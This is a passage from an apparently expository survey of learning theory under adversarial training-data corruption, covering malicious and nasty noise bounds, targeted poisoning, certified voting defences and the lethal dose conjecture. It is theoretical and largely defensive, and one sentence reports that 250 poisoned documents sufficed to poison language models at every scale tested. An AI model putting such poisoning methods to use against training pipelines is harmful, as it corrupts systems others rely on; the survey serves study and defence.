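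Running the algorithm many times on fresh data allows more noise, because only one run has to be clean. At η = (ln s)/s, which is about 0.0069 for s = 1,000, a run is clean with probability (1 − η)^s, or about one in 1,000. Half of the clean runs produce a good rule, so about one run in 2,000 succeeds. With 8,400 runs, the chance that none succeeds is under 2%. The learner can't identify the clean runs, but it can test all 8,400 rules on a further sample and keep the one with the fewest disagreements. By the argument behind Theorem 7, a few thousand test examples from each source are enough at ε = 0.1, as long as η is at most ε/8.

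Rerunning raises the tolerable rate sevenfold but requires about 8.4 million examples instead of 1,000. (Kearns and Li use a more cautious estimate of the chance of a clean run, which would require about 8.2 million runs.) The running time stays polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The gain is modest for rich classes. Any learner needs at least on the order of d/ε honest examples, so the conversion cannot tolerate a noise rate above about (ε/d) ln(d/ε). For conjunctions over n attributes, it tolerates (ε/n) ln(n/ε), a logarithmic factor better than Valiant's positive-only algorithm. Special-purpose algorithms can do much better, as one does for symmetric functions, but Servedio wrote in a 2025 survey that improving on (ln s)/s without assumptions about the distribution generally "seems quite challenging".

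### Why conjunctions are hard

The difficulty with conjunctions is computational, as Kearns and Li showed by connecting them to set cover, a classic optimization problem. Suppose a town can build fire stations at three sites. Site 1 would cost 3 million and serve districts A and B, site 2 would cost 2 million and serve B and C, and site 3 would cost 1 million and serve only C. The problem is to find the cheapest selection of sites that serves every district.

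This becomes a learning problem if each site has an attribute and each district is a negative example that fails the attributes of the sites serving it. A fails attribute 1, B fails 1 and 2, and C fails 2 and 3. A conjunction rejects a district's example exactly when it includes the attribute of a site that serves the district. The conjunctions "1 and 3" and "1 and 2" both reject all three examples, and both pairs of sites serve the whole town.

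The positive source encodes the costs. Most of its examples pass every attribute, but some fail just one, and they fail attribute 1, 2 or 3 in the ratio 3:2:1. The conjunction "1 and 3" therefore rejects examples in proportion to 4, its cost in millions, and "1 and 2" in proportion to 5. The cheapest selection corresponds to the conjunction that rejects all the negative examples and the fewest positive ones. If that conjunction is the true rule, the positive examples it rejects must come from the adversary, and their frequency is the noise rate. A learner that tolerates a noise rate of ε/r has to find a conjunction that rejects not much more than r times as many positive examples. More precisely, by Theorem 19, an efficient learner that outputs conjunctions and tolerates ε/r would find a selection costing at most 2r times the minimum.

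The standard greedy method for set cover repeatedly adds the site with the lowest cost per newly served district. With m districts, its total cost is at most about ln m times the minimum. Kearns and Li wrote in 1993 that a substantial improvement would be a breakthrough. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So an efficient learner of this kind almost certainly falls short of the ceiling by a factor that grows at least as the logarithm of the number of attributes. The result does not apply to learners that may output other kinds of rules.

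The connection also works in the learner's favour when only a few attributes matter. Suppose the true conjunction has at most s conditions out of n. The learner treats each possible condition as a site that covers the negative examples it rejects, with a weight equal to the share of positive examples it rejects. It then greedily selects conditions with low total weight that cover all but a fraction ε/2 of the negative examples, since some of those are corrupted. Each condition in the true rule rejects only corrupted positive examples, so at noise rate η the true rule has a total weight of at most about sη, and the greedy selection's weight is larger by at most a logarithmic factor. The learner can therefore tolerate a noise rate on the order of ε/(s log(s log n/ε)). With 10 relevant attributes out of 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.0015, ignoring constants, compared with 0.00001 for ε/n.

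Theorem 20 extends the idea to every class. An efficient algorithm that gets within a factor r of the fewest possible disagreements yields a learner that tolerates a malicious noise rate of ε/(8r). Conversely, a learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r yields an algorithm that gets within a factor 2r of the fewest disagreements.

### Linear separators

A linear separator accepts an input if a weighted sum of its d features is large enough. Linear programming quickly finds one that fits uncorrupted data, but nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the separator that disagrees with the fewest labels. Researchers have looked for assumptions about the uncorrupted data that make the problem easier. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) compares the results of efficient algorithms under each assumption.

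| Algorithm | Assumption about the honest data | Tolerated noise rate, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | none | ε/d |
| Smooth boosting (2003) | margin γ | εγ |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) | uniform on a sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) | isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
| Long and Servedio (2011) | margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | isotropic log-concave | ε |
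| Talwar (2020) | margin and log-concave clusters | γ |
| Shen | margin and log-concave clusters | a constant |

A margin of γ means that every honest example lies at least γ from the boundary. Rocco Servedio's smooth boosting uses this margin. Boosting builds an accurate rule out of many weak ones by putting more and more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. This backfires under malicious noise, because good rules keep getting the false examples wrong and the weight on those examples keeps growing. Smooth boosting limits this by capping the weight of any single example. It tolerates a noise rate of εγ, which is a hundred times ε/d when d = 10,000 and γ = 0.01.

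Other algorithms rely on the shape of the distribution. A log-concave distribution has a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially, as a Gaussian does, and it is isotropic if it is centred at zero with the same spread in every direction. In work first released in 2013, Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long gave an algorithm for isotropic log-concave distributions that tolerates a malicious noise rate on the order of ε. It repeatedly concentrates on examples near its current boundary, reduces the weight of outliers among them and adjusts the boundary. The algorithm is efficient, and its noise tolerance matches the general limit up to a constant factor.

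### Passing the ceiling

Shen assumes a margin and a convenient data shape, which let a learner tolerate more noise than the general limit allows. The honest data must come from at most 64 equally common log-concave clusters, each with a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in any direction, and the margin must be at least 16 log(2/ε)/√d. The algorithm then tolerates malicious noise at a rate of 2^(−32), however small ε is.

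The algorithm first gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted data are not too spread out in any direction. This limits the influence of false examples placed far away. It then minimizes the weighted hinge loss, a penalty on examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Suppose the resulting separator misclassified an honest example. Under Shen's assumptions, nearly every honest example has a sizeable share of the honest data close to it, as measured along the separator's direction. Those neighbours would all pull the boundary the same way. If their combined pull is stronger than any the false examples can exert, the separator can't have minimized the loss.

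The adversary in the proof of the ceiling won by outnumbering the honest examples at a rare point. Here each cluster holds at least 1/64 of the honest data, so an adversary would need a noise rate of at least 1/65, about 1.5%, to match a whole cluster with false examples. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, shows that if the number of clusters is unrestricted, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)), even with a margin and log-concave clusters. The same floor applies to randomized rules on arbitrary data. Li's proof needs at least (1 − η)/η clusters.

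The guarantee is remarkable in theory but very weak numerically. The noise rate 2^(−32) is about one in 4.3 billion, so it exceeds ε/(1 + ε) only when the target error ε is below about one in 4.3 billion. At ε = 0.1, the required margin is about 48 times the largest standard deviation allowed for the clusters. With 100 features and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 270 billion examples, of which about 63 may be false. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, but also wrote that the approach could not get close to a noise rate of one half.

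Zeng and Shen's sparse version, for separators that use only s of the d features, tolerates a noise rate of 2^(−28), about one in 270 million. It requires a margin of 8(log(1/ε) + 1)/√d, or about 26 standard deviations at ε = 0.1. They estimate that a more careful proof would raise the tolerated rate to 2^(−9)/k² for k clusters, which is about 0.2% for one cluster and one in two million for 64. Its main advantage is that it needs less data, on the order of s² log⁵ d examples compared with d log⁴ d for Shen's algorithm. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly one-eleventh as many examples, before constants.

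Li attributes the tiny rates to how these algorithms limit outliers. They control only the variance of the weighted data, so the total pull of the false examples can still be proportional to √η. To keep it below the pull of the honest neighbours, η has to be smaller than the square of an already small number. Ignoring constants, if that number is 0.001, the tolerable rate is one in a million, and controlling fourth powers as well as squares would raise it to about one in ten thousand. Controlling higher powers would raise it further, but the computation grows quickly, and the rate can never exceed a quarter of the share of honest data that surrounds each example.

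Li also proves that no method that limits outliers by variance alone, without knowing which examples are false, can avoid the √η. Nor can such a method avoid the margin's dependence on log(1/ε), because a learner that wants a smaller error must verify that there are enough honest neighbours further out in the tails, and variance gives little information about the tails. These results apply to methods that filter the data once using averages such as variance. Shen had suggested that running the algorithm repeatedly, as Awasthi, Balcan and Long do, might remove the logarithm from the margin. Whether it does remains open.

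## When the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt

In the malicious noise model, the adversary chooses what the false examples look like, but the draws it controls are selected at random. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) lets the adversary choose the draws as well. At low noise rates, this roughly doubles the smallest error that a fixed rule can guarantee. It can also make learning harder for fast algorithms, depending on whether they must work on every distribution or only on one.

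### Deleting honest examples

Under nasty noise at rate η, the adversary first sees all n examples, honest and correctly labeled. It then picks some of them and replaces each with anything it likes. The number it may replace is random, with the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. The average is therefore ηn, as with malicious noise. (The adversary may save its larger budgets for the samples where they do the most damage.)

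Many later authors let the adversary replace exactly a fraction η of the examples, a model statisticians call strong contamination. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) calls it bounded contamination and extends an efficient algorithm for linear separators over yes-or-no attributes to handle it. Some steps of that algorithm need so few examples that the examples are unlikely to include a corrupted one.

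Suppose that 40 of 1,000 soil readings lie close to the edge of the plant's range, and only these show where the range begins. At η = 0.05, a malicious adversary controls about 50 readings picked by chance, and on average only two of them are among the 40. A nasty adversary can replace all 40 and still have about ten replacements left. As Blanc and colleagues describe it, the malicious adversary in effect adds ηn false examples to (1 − η)n honest ones that it cannot change, whereas the nasty adversary removes ηn honest examples of its choice and then adds ηn false ones. The nasty adversary also has better information, because a malicious adversary must choose each false example before it sees the later draws.

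### Twice the error

Suppose two rules disagree only at pH 5.5, where a fraction 2η of the honest readings fall. The adversary picks half of the readings at 5.5 at random and flips their labels. It changes each reading in the sample with probability 2η × 1/2 = η, its full budget. Whichever rule is true, the labels at 5.5 then look like tosses of a fair coin. A fixed rule must give one answer there, and if that answer is wrong, its error is 2η. More data would not help, because the labels would be evenly split under either rule.

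At η = 0.05, a sample of 1,000 has about 100 readings at pH 5.5, and a nasty adversary relabels 50 of them to force an error of 10%. A malicious adversary's 50 false readings can offset only 50 of the 950 honest ones, which forces an error of 50/950, or about 5.3%. Each nasty corruption shifts the balance by two readings because it removes an honest one and adds a false one. For a target error of 0.1, the tolerable noise rate therefore drops from about 9.1% under malicious noise to 5% under nasty noise.

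The adversary in this proof changes only labels, so the doubling also applies to an adversary that can only relabel. Adversarial labels did little harm when the examples were picked at random, because correct labels stayed in the majority at every point. An adversary that picks the examples can concentrate its flips on one point. It doesn't need to see the sample, since it could decide in advance to flip half of the labels at 5.5. The doubling therefore comes from selecting examples by their content.

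Bshouty and colleagues also proved a matching upper bound. For any class of finite VC dimension, a learner can reach any error ε above 2η, with a number of examples that grows polynomially as ε approaches 2η. The learner only needs to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. The adversary replaces about ηn of the n examples, and the true rule disagrees only with replaced ones. The chosen rule has no more disagreements than the true rule, so it makes at most about ηn mistakes on the surviving honest examples. It might also be wrong on all ηn honest examples that the adversary removed, for a total of at most about 2ηn mistakes on the original sample. Since that sample was honest, the rule's true error is at most about 2η. As with malicious noise, finding the best-fitting rule can be slow, although Bshouty and colleagues found efficient algorithms for a fairly wide family of classes.

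### Coin tosses and a known distribution

A rule that tosses a coin at pH 5.5 has an error of only η in the example above. Blanc showed that the lowest error randomized rules can guarantee is 1.5η if the learner must handle every distribution, and η if it knows the distribution of honest inputs.

The algorithm that is optimal for malicious noise achieves an error of 1.5η in this setting. Its error on the surviving honest examples is at most about η/(2(1 − η)). These examples make up a fraction 1 − η of the original sample, so they contribute at most about η/2 to the error on that sample. The removed examples contribute at most η.

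The adversary has to delete examples to force an error of 1.5η. Suppose points A and B each hold a fraction η of the honest data, and thousands of rare points share the rest. The adversary deletes almost all the examples at B, leaving about as many as a typical rare point has, and gives those the wrong label. It replaces the deleted examples with false ones at A, until the labels there are evenly split. The learner can do no better than guess at random at A, which adds η/2 to its error. It cannot tell B from the rare points, so it predicts the false label there, which adds another η.

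A learner that knew the distribution would detect that B appeared far too rarely. A clean sample of unlabeled inputs can substitute for that knowledge, although Blanc's algorithm for this case is not efficient. The lowest errors a learner can guarantee at η = 0.05 are as follows.

| Noise | Fixed rule | Rule that tosses coins |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, any distribution | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty, any distribution | 10% | 7.5% |
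| Nasty, known distribution | 10% | 5% |

### Deletion as a change of distribution

These figures are for learners with unlimited computing time. Blanc and colleagues studied efficient algorithms, which run in polynomial time. Any algorithm that tolerates nasty noise also tolerates malicious noise at the same rate, but the converse was unknown. Smooth boosting and rerunning a learner until its data are clean both worked for malicious noise, but nobody had extended either method to nasty noise.

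Blanc and colleagues proved a converse for algorithms that work on every distribution. If one of them efficiently learns a class to error ε with malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient algorithm also learns it with nasty noise at rate η, to an error of about

ε(1 − η) + η.

Suppose first that the adversary has to plan its corruptions before seeing the sample, and that it deletes every reading at pH 5.5, which is 5% of the honest data. The remaining honest readings are distributed like a sample from a region where the soil never has a pH of 5.5. An algorithm that works on every distribution also works in that region, and it can treat the readings that the adversary adds as ordinary malicious noise. Its error is therefore at most ε on the surviving 95% of the distribution. It may be wrong on all of the deleted 5%, which gives the formula.

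With the best fixed rule for malicious noise, ε is 0.0526 and the formula gives 0.10. With the best randomized rule, ε is 0.0263 and the formula gives 0.075. Each result equals the corresponding floor for nasty noise. Blanc concludes that no general conversion can have a smaller overhead.

An adversary that sees the sample before corrupting it can have a real advantage. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate how many equally common values a source produces. If there are a million, 3,000 draws will contain only four or five repeats. The statistician can use the number of repeats to estimate the number of values, but an adversary that sees the draws can ruin the estimate by deleting those few repeats. To guard against this, the statistician could collect 3 million draws and use a random 3,000 of them. The adversary would then have to delete about two thirds of the data to remove every repeat.

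Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this remedy works in general. A learner that runs on a random subsample of a large enough dataset does almost as well against an adversary that sees the data as against one that doesn't. They conclude that hiding a dataset from an attacker adds little robustness. The required dataset size is polynomial. To run on a subsample of n examples with at most δ extra probability of failure, the learner must collect on the order of n⁴(ln|X|)²/δ⁴ examples, where |X| is the number of possible examples. For a subsample of 100 examples with 30 yes-or-no attributes and δ = 0.05, that is about 7 × 10¹⁵, before constants. The equivalence is therefore useful for determining which classes are learnable in principle, but not for estimating how much data a practical system needs.

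### Why testing on held-out data fails

Halving the probability of failure, δ, by collecting more data takes 16 times as many examples. Without noise, the learner needs far fewer if it runs on separate batches and keeps the rule that does best on held-out examples, as in Kearns and Li's conversion. If each run fails half the time, ten runs all fail less than once in a thousand times. This still works against malicious noise if the learner draws the held-out examples last, because the adversary corrupts the training batches without knowing what those examples will be.

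A nasty adversary sees the test examples before it corrupts anything, so it can plant information about them in the training batches. Blanc and colleagues constructed a case where this makes testing useless. The learner only has to choose between "always yes" and "always no". The case has 100 times as many ordinary inputs as the sample has examples. It also has special inputs, which never occur in honest data and each encode a list of ordinary inputs.

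The learner nearly always identifies the right answer from the majority of labels, but it outputs the correct rule only about 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it outputs a strange rule that is right about the inputs on a list it found in its batch and wrong about all other ordinary inputs. The adversary can exploit this without any false labels by replacing some examples with a special input that lists every ordinary input in the sample, including the test examples. The strange rules then get every test example right, although they are wrong on at least 99% of the distribution. They tie with the correct rules, so a random choice among the top scorers picks a strange one about 10% of the time, no matter how many runs or test examples there are.

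The learner can fix this by skipping the test. It shuffles its data, splits them into k batches and learns one rule from each. For every new input, it picks one of the k rules at random and gives that rule's answer. The error of this combined rule is the average error of the k rules. In the example, about a tenth of the rules are strange, so the combined rule is wrong about 10% of the time. That is much better than a 10% chance of ending up with a rule that is almost always wrong.

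The adversary might still try to make unusually many batches fail at once. After the shuffle, the batches' original honest contents are independent, and so are the numbers of corruptions in them. The adversary controls only how it matches corruptions to contents. Suppose it could push the average error well above the learner's expected error on some small fraction δ of occasions. If k is large, a batch picked at random from one of those occasions is statistically almost like any other batch. An adversary facing a single run could then use the same corruptions routinely and push the expected error above its guaranteed limit, contradicting the guarantee.

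With the constants in the proof, about 13,700 batches are enough to keep the extra error below 0.05 in all but one case in 1,000, and about 26,100 are enough for all but one case in a million. The combined rule is randomized, and whether a fixed rule can do equally well is an open question.

### Contradictions as evidence of tampering

An algorithm designed for one distribution loses its guarantee when deletions change that distribution. For such algorithms, Blanc and colleagues found that the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can differ by any constant factor r. For each r, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy from uniformly distributed inputs with malicious noise at some rate η. With nasty noise at rate η/r, no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy on that class. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions,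 which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The class has two kinds of input. On "value" inputs, the labels look random to anyone without a secret key. The "key" inputs come in blocks, and all uncorrupted labels within a block are the same. Each block's label is one bit of a codeword that encodes the key. The code is redundant, so even if many bits are missing, the learner can narrow the codeword down to a short list and test each candidate key on the value inputs.

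A malicious adversary can add false labels to a block but cannot remove the honest ones. The learner then finds many labels of both kinds in a block where honest labels would all agree. More generally, if the same input appears with both labels, at least one of the two examples is false, because a single rule labels all the honest data. The learner can therefore use contradictory pairs to locate corruption. Here it marks the bit as unknown, and the code tolerates missing bits.

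The codewords in this class contain very few 1s, so a nasty adversary can relabel every 1 in a block as 0 within its corruption limit, and the resulting data don't look unusual. The learner receives a string of zeros whatever the key was, and the value inputs alone don't help identify the key.

The gap is wide only at tiny noise rates. With one choice of the proof's parameters, the efficient algorithm tolerates malicious noise at 0.013%, while nasty noise at 0.0015% defeats every efficient algorithm, a ratio of almost nine. In this construction the ratio grows only with the logarithm of 1/η, so a ratio of 100 would need a nasty noise rate of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Blanc and colleagues call the class artificial and leave open which natural classes have a gap.

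### Algorithms that ignore contradictions

A common way to handle contradictory examples is to discard them in pairs. If three readings at exactly pH 5.5 are labeled "survived" and one is labeled "died", the algorithm cancels one of each and keeps two "survived". Blanc and colleagues call algorithms that do this ICE algorithms, for "ignore contradictory examples". Many algorithms do it implicitly. If an algorithm codes labels as +1 and −1 and uses the data only through averages of some quantity multiplied by the label, a contradictory pair adds nothing to the total.

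If an efficient ICE algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η on some distribution, then an efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise on that distribution at rate cη, for any constant c below one half, with almost the same error. This holds because a malicious adversary can delete an honest example from an ICE algorithm's data by inserting a copy with the opposite label, which makes the algorithm discard both. To imitate a nasty adversary that replaces 20 examples, it inserts 20 examples to cancel honest ones and 20 more to add the false ones. Nasty noise at 2% is therefore no worse for such an algorithm than malicious noise at about 4%.

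The factor of two is the best possible, again assuming one-way functions exist. In the class that proves this, the key inputs make up slightly more than a fraction η of the distribution. A nasty adversary with a noise rate slightly above η/2 can relabel half of the key examples, which leaves the labels in every block evenly split and destroys all information about the key. A malicious adversary at rate η, however, cannot add enough false examples to match the honest key examples.

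Ignoring contradictions thus limits the gap between the two kinds of noise, but it also discards evidence of tampering. In the class with the arbitrarily large gap, the algorithm that used this evidence tolerated more malicious noise than any efficient ICE algorithm could. Nobody knows whether this also happens in a natural class.

### Appending and editing

Malicious noise fits an attacker who can add false examples to the training data but cannot change or remove honest ones, like the attacker in Kloft and Laskov's description of file permissions. In principle, it makes little difference if the attacker reads the whole dataset first. Blanc and colleagues show that a learner that tolerates ordinary malicious noise can also handle an adversary that sees every example before adding its own, provided the learner collects enough data to run on a random subsample.

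Nasty noise fits an attacker who can edit a stored dataset and can therefore search for the few examples that matter and remove or relabel them. An attacker who can change only the labels can still force an error of 2η on a fixed rule. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 honest examples and the learned rule must have an error below 10%. In theory, a learner with unlimited computing time can tolerate almost 10,000 appended examples but fewer than 5,000 edited ones.

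An append-only attacker can also cause some deletions if the system discards data automatically. For example, if a cleaning step removes conflicting records in pairs, the attacker can delete one honest record with each false record they send.

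## When the attacker wants one particular mistake

The guarantees so far limit a rule's average error, which may not help the owner of an intrusion detector. An intruder needs only one kind of request to get through. If such requests make up less than 1% of the traffic, a rule with 1% error can misclassify all of them.

Targeted poisoning corrupts the training data to change the learner's answer on one particular input. In the version studied in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), the n honest examples and the test input come from the same distribution. The adversary sees all of them, then replaces up to ηn of the examples. The learner trains on the resulting data without knowing the test input, and it fails if its rule gets that input wrong. Its error is the probability, over the draw of the honest examples and the test input, that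 some permitted corruption makes it fail.

A targeted adversary has the same power as a nasty-noise adversary but also knows the test input. It can therefore corrupt the dataset differently for each input, using its full budget each time, whereas a nasty-noise adversary must cause all its mistakes with a single corrupted dataset.

### A fresh budget for every target

Hanneke and colleagues proved that the lowest error a learner can guarantee against an attacker who wants one particular mistake grows in proportion to dη, where d is the VC dimension. The result assumes that some rule in the class fits the honest data perfectly. If the attacker has no target, the corresponding error is about η or 2η, regardless of d.

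Suppose a detector has to learn which of 21 kinds of web request are safe, and it can't infer anything about one kind from the others. Any combination of kinds could be safe, so d = 21. One kind makes up 90% of the traffic and the other 20 make up 0.5% each. In 10,000 training examples, each rare kind appears about 50 times. At η = 1%, the adversary can replace 100 examples.

With 100 label changes, an untargeted adversary can evenly split the labels of four rare kinds of example, which forces an error of 2% on a fixed rule. A targeted adversary needs only 50 changes to relabel every example of whichever rare kind the test input belongs to.

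The learner then receives 50 examples of that kind labeled "safe". Either the kind is safe and the adversary did nothing, or it is unsafe and the adversary changed every label. The data are the same in both cases, and examples of other kinds don't help tell them apart. If each rare kind is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, any learner is wrong about the target at least half the time. Rare kinds make up 10% of the traffic, so for some assignment of true labels the error is at least 5%. A learner that predicts the labels it was given does worse, with an error of 10%.

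The factor d is the number of inputs the learner needs separate evidence about. Each can be rare enough for the adversary to overwhelm the evidence about it, and together they can make up a share of the traffic proportional to dη. As with nasty noise, a larger sample doesn't help.

The formal lower bound is weaker than the example because the proof uses more conservative counting. The error is at least dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller, for every sample of at least 1/η examples. This holds even if the learner uses randomness that the adversary cannot see.

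### Training on separate batches

Hanneke and colleagues prove the matching upper bound by splitting the data into batches, training one model on each, and taking a majority vote. Suppose the learner has 100,000 soil readings and wants to learn an interval (d = 2) with η = 0.1%. The method makes 700 batches of about 143 readings. The adversary can change 100 readings, so it can spoil at most 100 of the 700 votes.

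The proof uses a learning algorithm whose average error after s honest examples is at most d/(s + 1), here 2/144 or about 1.4%. So on average, at most 1.4% of the 700 models would get the test input wrong on honest data. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than a sixth of them get it wrong is at most six times as large, about 8.3%. Otherwise, at most 116 models are wrong on honest data, and adding the 100 spoiled votes brings the total to at most 216, well short of a majority.

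In general the error is at most 42dη. Each batch must be limited to about 1/(7η) examples so that the adversary cannot corrupt most of the batches, and a model trained on so few examples has an error proportional to dη.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds, 42 and 1/32, differ by a factor of 1,344, and Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimize them. With 21 kinds of request and η = 1%, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. It guarantees an error below 10% only if η is less than about one in 8,800.

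### Certificates that count points

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, applied the same idea to neural networks. Their method also gives each prediction a certificate, a number of training points an attacker could add or remove without changing that prediction.

A hash function, a fixed formula applied to the example itself, decides which model trains on each example. Adding or removing one point therefore changes the training data of only one model and can change only one vote. Suppose 36 of 50 models classify a request as an intrusion and 14 classify it as normal. Each poisoned point can switch at most one vote from intrusion to normal. Ten points can bring the vote to 26 to 24, which still blocks the request, and an eleventh can produce a tie. The certificate therefore covers ten poisoned points, or eleven if the detector treats ties as intrusions.

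The certificate guarantees that if the attacker made at most ten changes, the clean data would have led to the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. The guarantee is the same whether the detector trained on a thousand examples or a million. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version may belong to one model's data and the new version to another's, so the certificate covers only five altered examples.

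Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fifth column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still had a correct and certified classification.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Certified changes | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
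| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 0.010% |

Digits are easy enough to recognize that a vote among 3,000 models, each trained on 20 images, is accurate even though the average model is right only half the time. Photographs need far more data per model, so fewer models can vote and the certificates cover only a small number of changes. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models trained this way, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy.

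*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates than these by letting each example train several models in a controlled pattern. A certificate is only a lower bound on the effort an attack needs. For linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) also computes an upper bound on the number of labels an attacker must change to flip the prediction for one test point.

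### The lethal dose conjecture

If a model needs n clean examples to classify an input reliably, a dataset of N examples can be split to train about N/n models, and an attacker has to spoil a sizeable fraction of them. Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) that no defence can do much better. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, then poisoning on the order of N/n examples should defeat any learner on that input. With n = 1,000 and N = 50,000, that is on the order of 50 poisoned examples.

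On this view, the number of poisoned points a learner can tolerate grows with the dataset. The tolerable fraction is about 1/n, which depends on how hard the input is to learn. Ordinary training does not guarantee this tolerance. In language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every scale tested.

If the conjecture holds, voting is optimal up to a constant factor, and a stronger defence would need a learner that requires less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the voting models on automatically varied copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, which allowed twice as many models and roughly doubled the certified attack size. On the traffic signs, the certified attack size more than tripled.

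Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for two simple tasks. In one, the learner has to memorize unrelated labels for m equally common inputs. It needs on the order of m examples before a given input is likely to appear, and an attacker can defeat it by relabeling every copy of that input, a fraction 1/m of the data. In the other, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups to k labels. For classes that form Gaussian clouds, they proved a lower bound on n and an upper bound on the necessary poison that are consistent with the conjecture, but they did not show that a learner can succeed with as few clean examples as the lower bound allows.

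With noisy labels, the conjecture cannot hold with the same constant for every task. Suppose the honest label of some input is "yes" 55% of the time, and a dataset has 100,000 examples of that input. A learner needs about 270 clean examples to identify the more common label with 95% confidence, so N/n is about 370. But if the learner takes the majority of all 100,000 labels, an attacker must add about 10,000 false ones to overturn the split of 55,000 to 45,000, which is about 27 times N/n. If the honest split is 51 to 49, N/n falls to about 15 and the attacker needs about 2,000 false labels, or about 135 times N/n. This multiple keeps rising as the split approaches even.

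The conjecture remains open in general for tasks with clean labels. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) describes it as rigorously proved only for the memorizing and matching tasks. The paper also notes that the conjecture may overestimate the effect of untargeted attacks, since the poison for one input may do nothing to another. In the web example, relabeling one rare kind of request takes 50 changes, so relabeling all 20 kinds takes 1,000.

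### A vanishing fraction of correctly labeled examples

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that an attacker can sometimes cause a particular mistake by changing on the order of √m of m training examples, even while keeping every label correct. As the training set grows, this number rises but makes up a smaller fraction of the data.

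The argument starts from the fact that a learner's answer depends partly on which sample it receives. Suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner makes the mistake whenever the sample has at least 5,116 heads, which happens about 1% of the time. A typical sample has about 5,000 heads, so an attacker can cause the mistake by changing about 116 tosses from tails to heads. Changing 233 tosses is enough for 99% of samples.

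The same is true of any set of bad samples, however complicated, as long as the examples are independent. This is an instance of concentration of measure. If honest data produce a bad sample with probability ε, an attacker who changes at most b examples can reach a bad sample from all but a fraction e^(−b²/m)/ε of samples. (Here ε is the learner's initial chance of getting the target wrong, not a limit on its overall error.) To succeed with probability at least 1 − γ, the attacker therefore needs at most

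b = √(m ln(1/(εγ))).

For ε = γ = 0.01, b is about 3.03√m. That is 304 of 10,000 examples (3%), 3,035 of a million (0.3%) or 30,350 of a hundred million (0.03%). As the dataset grows, b increases but its share of the examples shrinks towards zero.

The attacker turns the sample into another one that honest data could have produced, so the labels stay correct and checking them would not reveal the attack. The attacker must see the whole sample first and be able to replace any part of it. The learner must also be deterministic, so that its answer depends only on the sample. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist but gives no fast way to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) addressed this gap with attacks that run in polynomial time.

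Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had studied a weaker attacker in 2017, in a model called p-tampering, which is malicious noise at rate p except that the attacker must use correct labels. Against a deterministic learner with some constant chance of error on the target, this attacker can always raise that chance by an amount on the order of p. At p = 3%, the guaranteed increase is on the order of three percentage points. By contrast, the attacker who sees all 10,000 examples and chooses which 3% to replace can raise the chance of error from 1% to 99%.

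The √m attack is compatible with the guarantee for voting, which tolerates a constant fraction of corruption, because the attack formula requires more changes as ε shrinks. Suppose each of 700 models, trained on separate batches, has a 1% chance of getting a certain input wrong. The chance that a majority is wrong is below 10^(−490). With 100,000 examples in total, the formula then gives an attack of about 10,650 changes, whereas spoiling one example in each of 350 batches could be enough. The √m attack is therefore a danger mainly for inputs on which the learner was already somewhat unreliable.

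### The best known bounds with noisy labels

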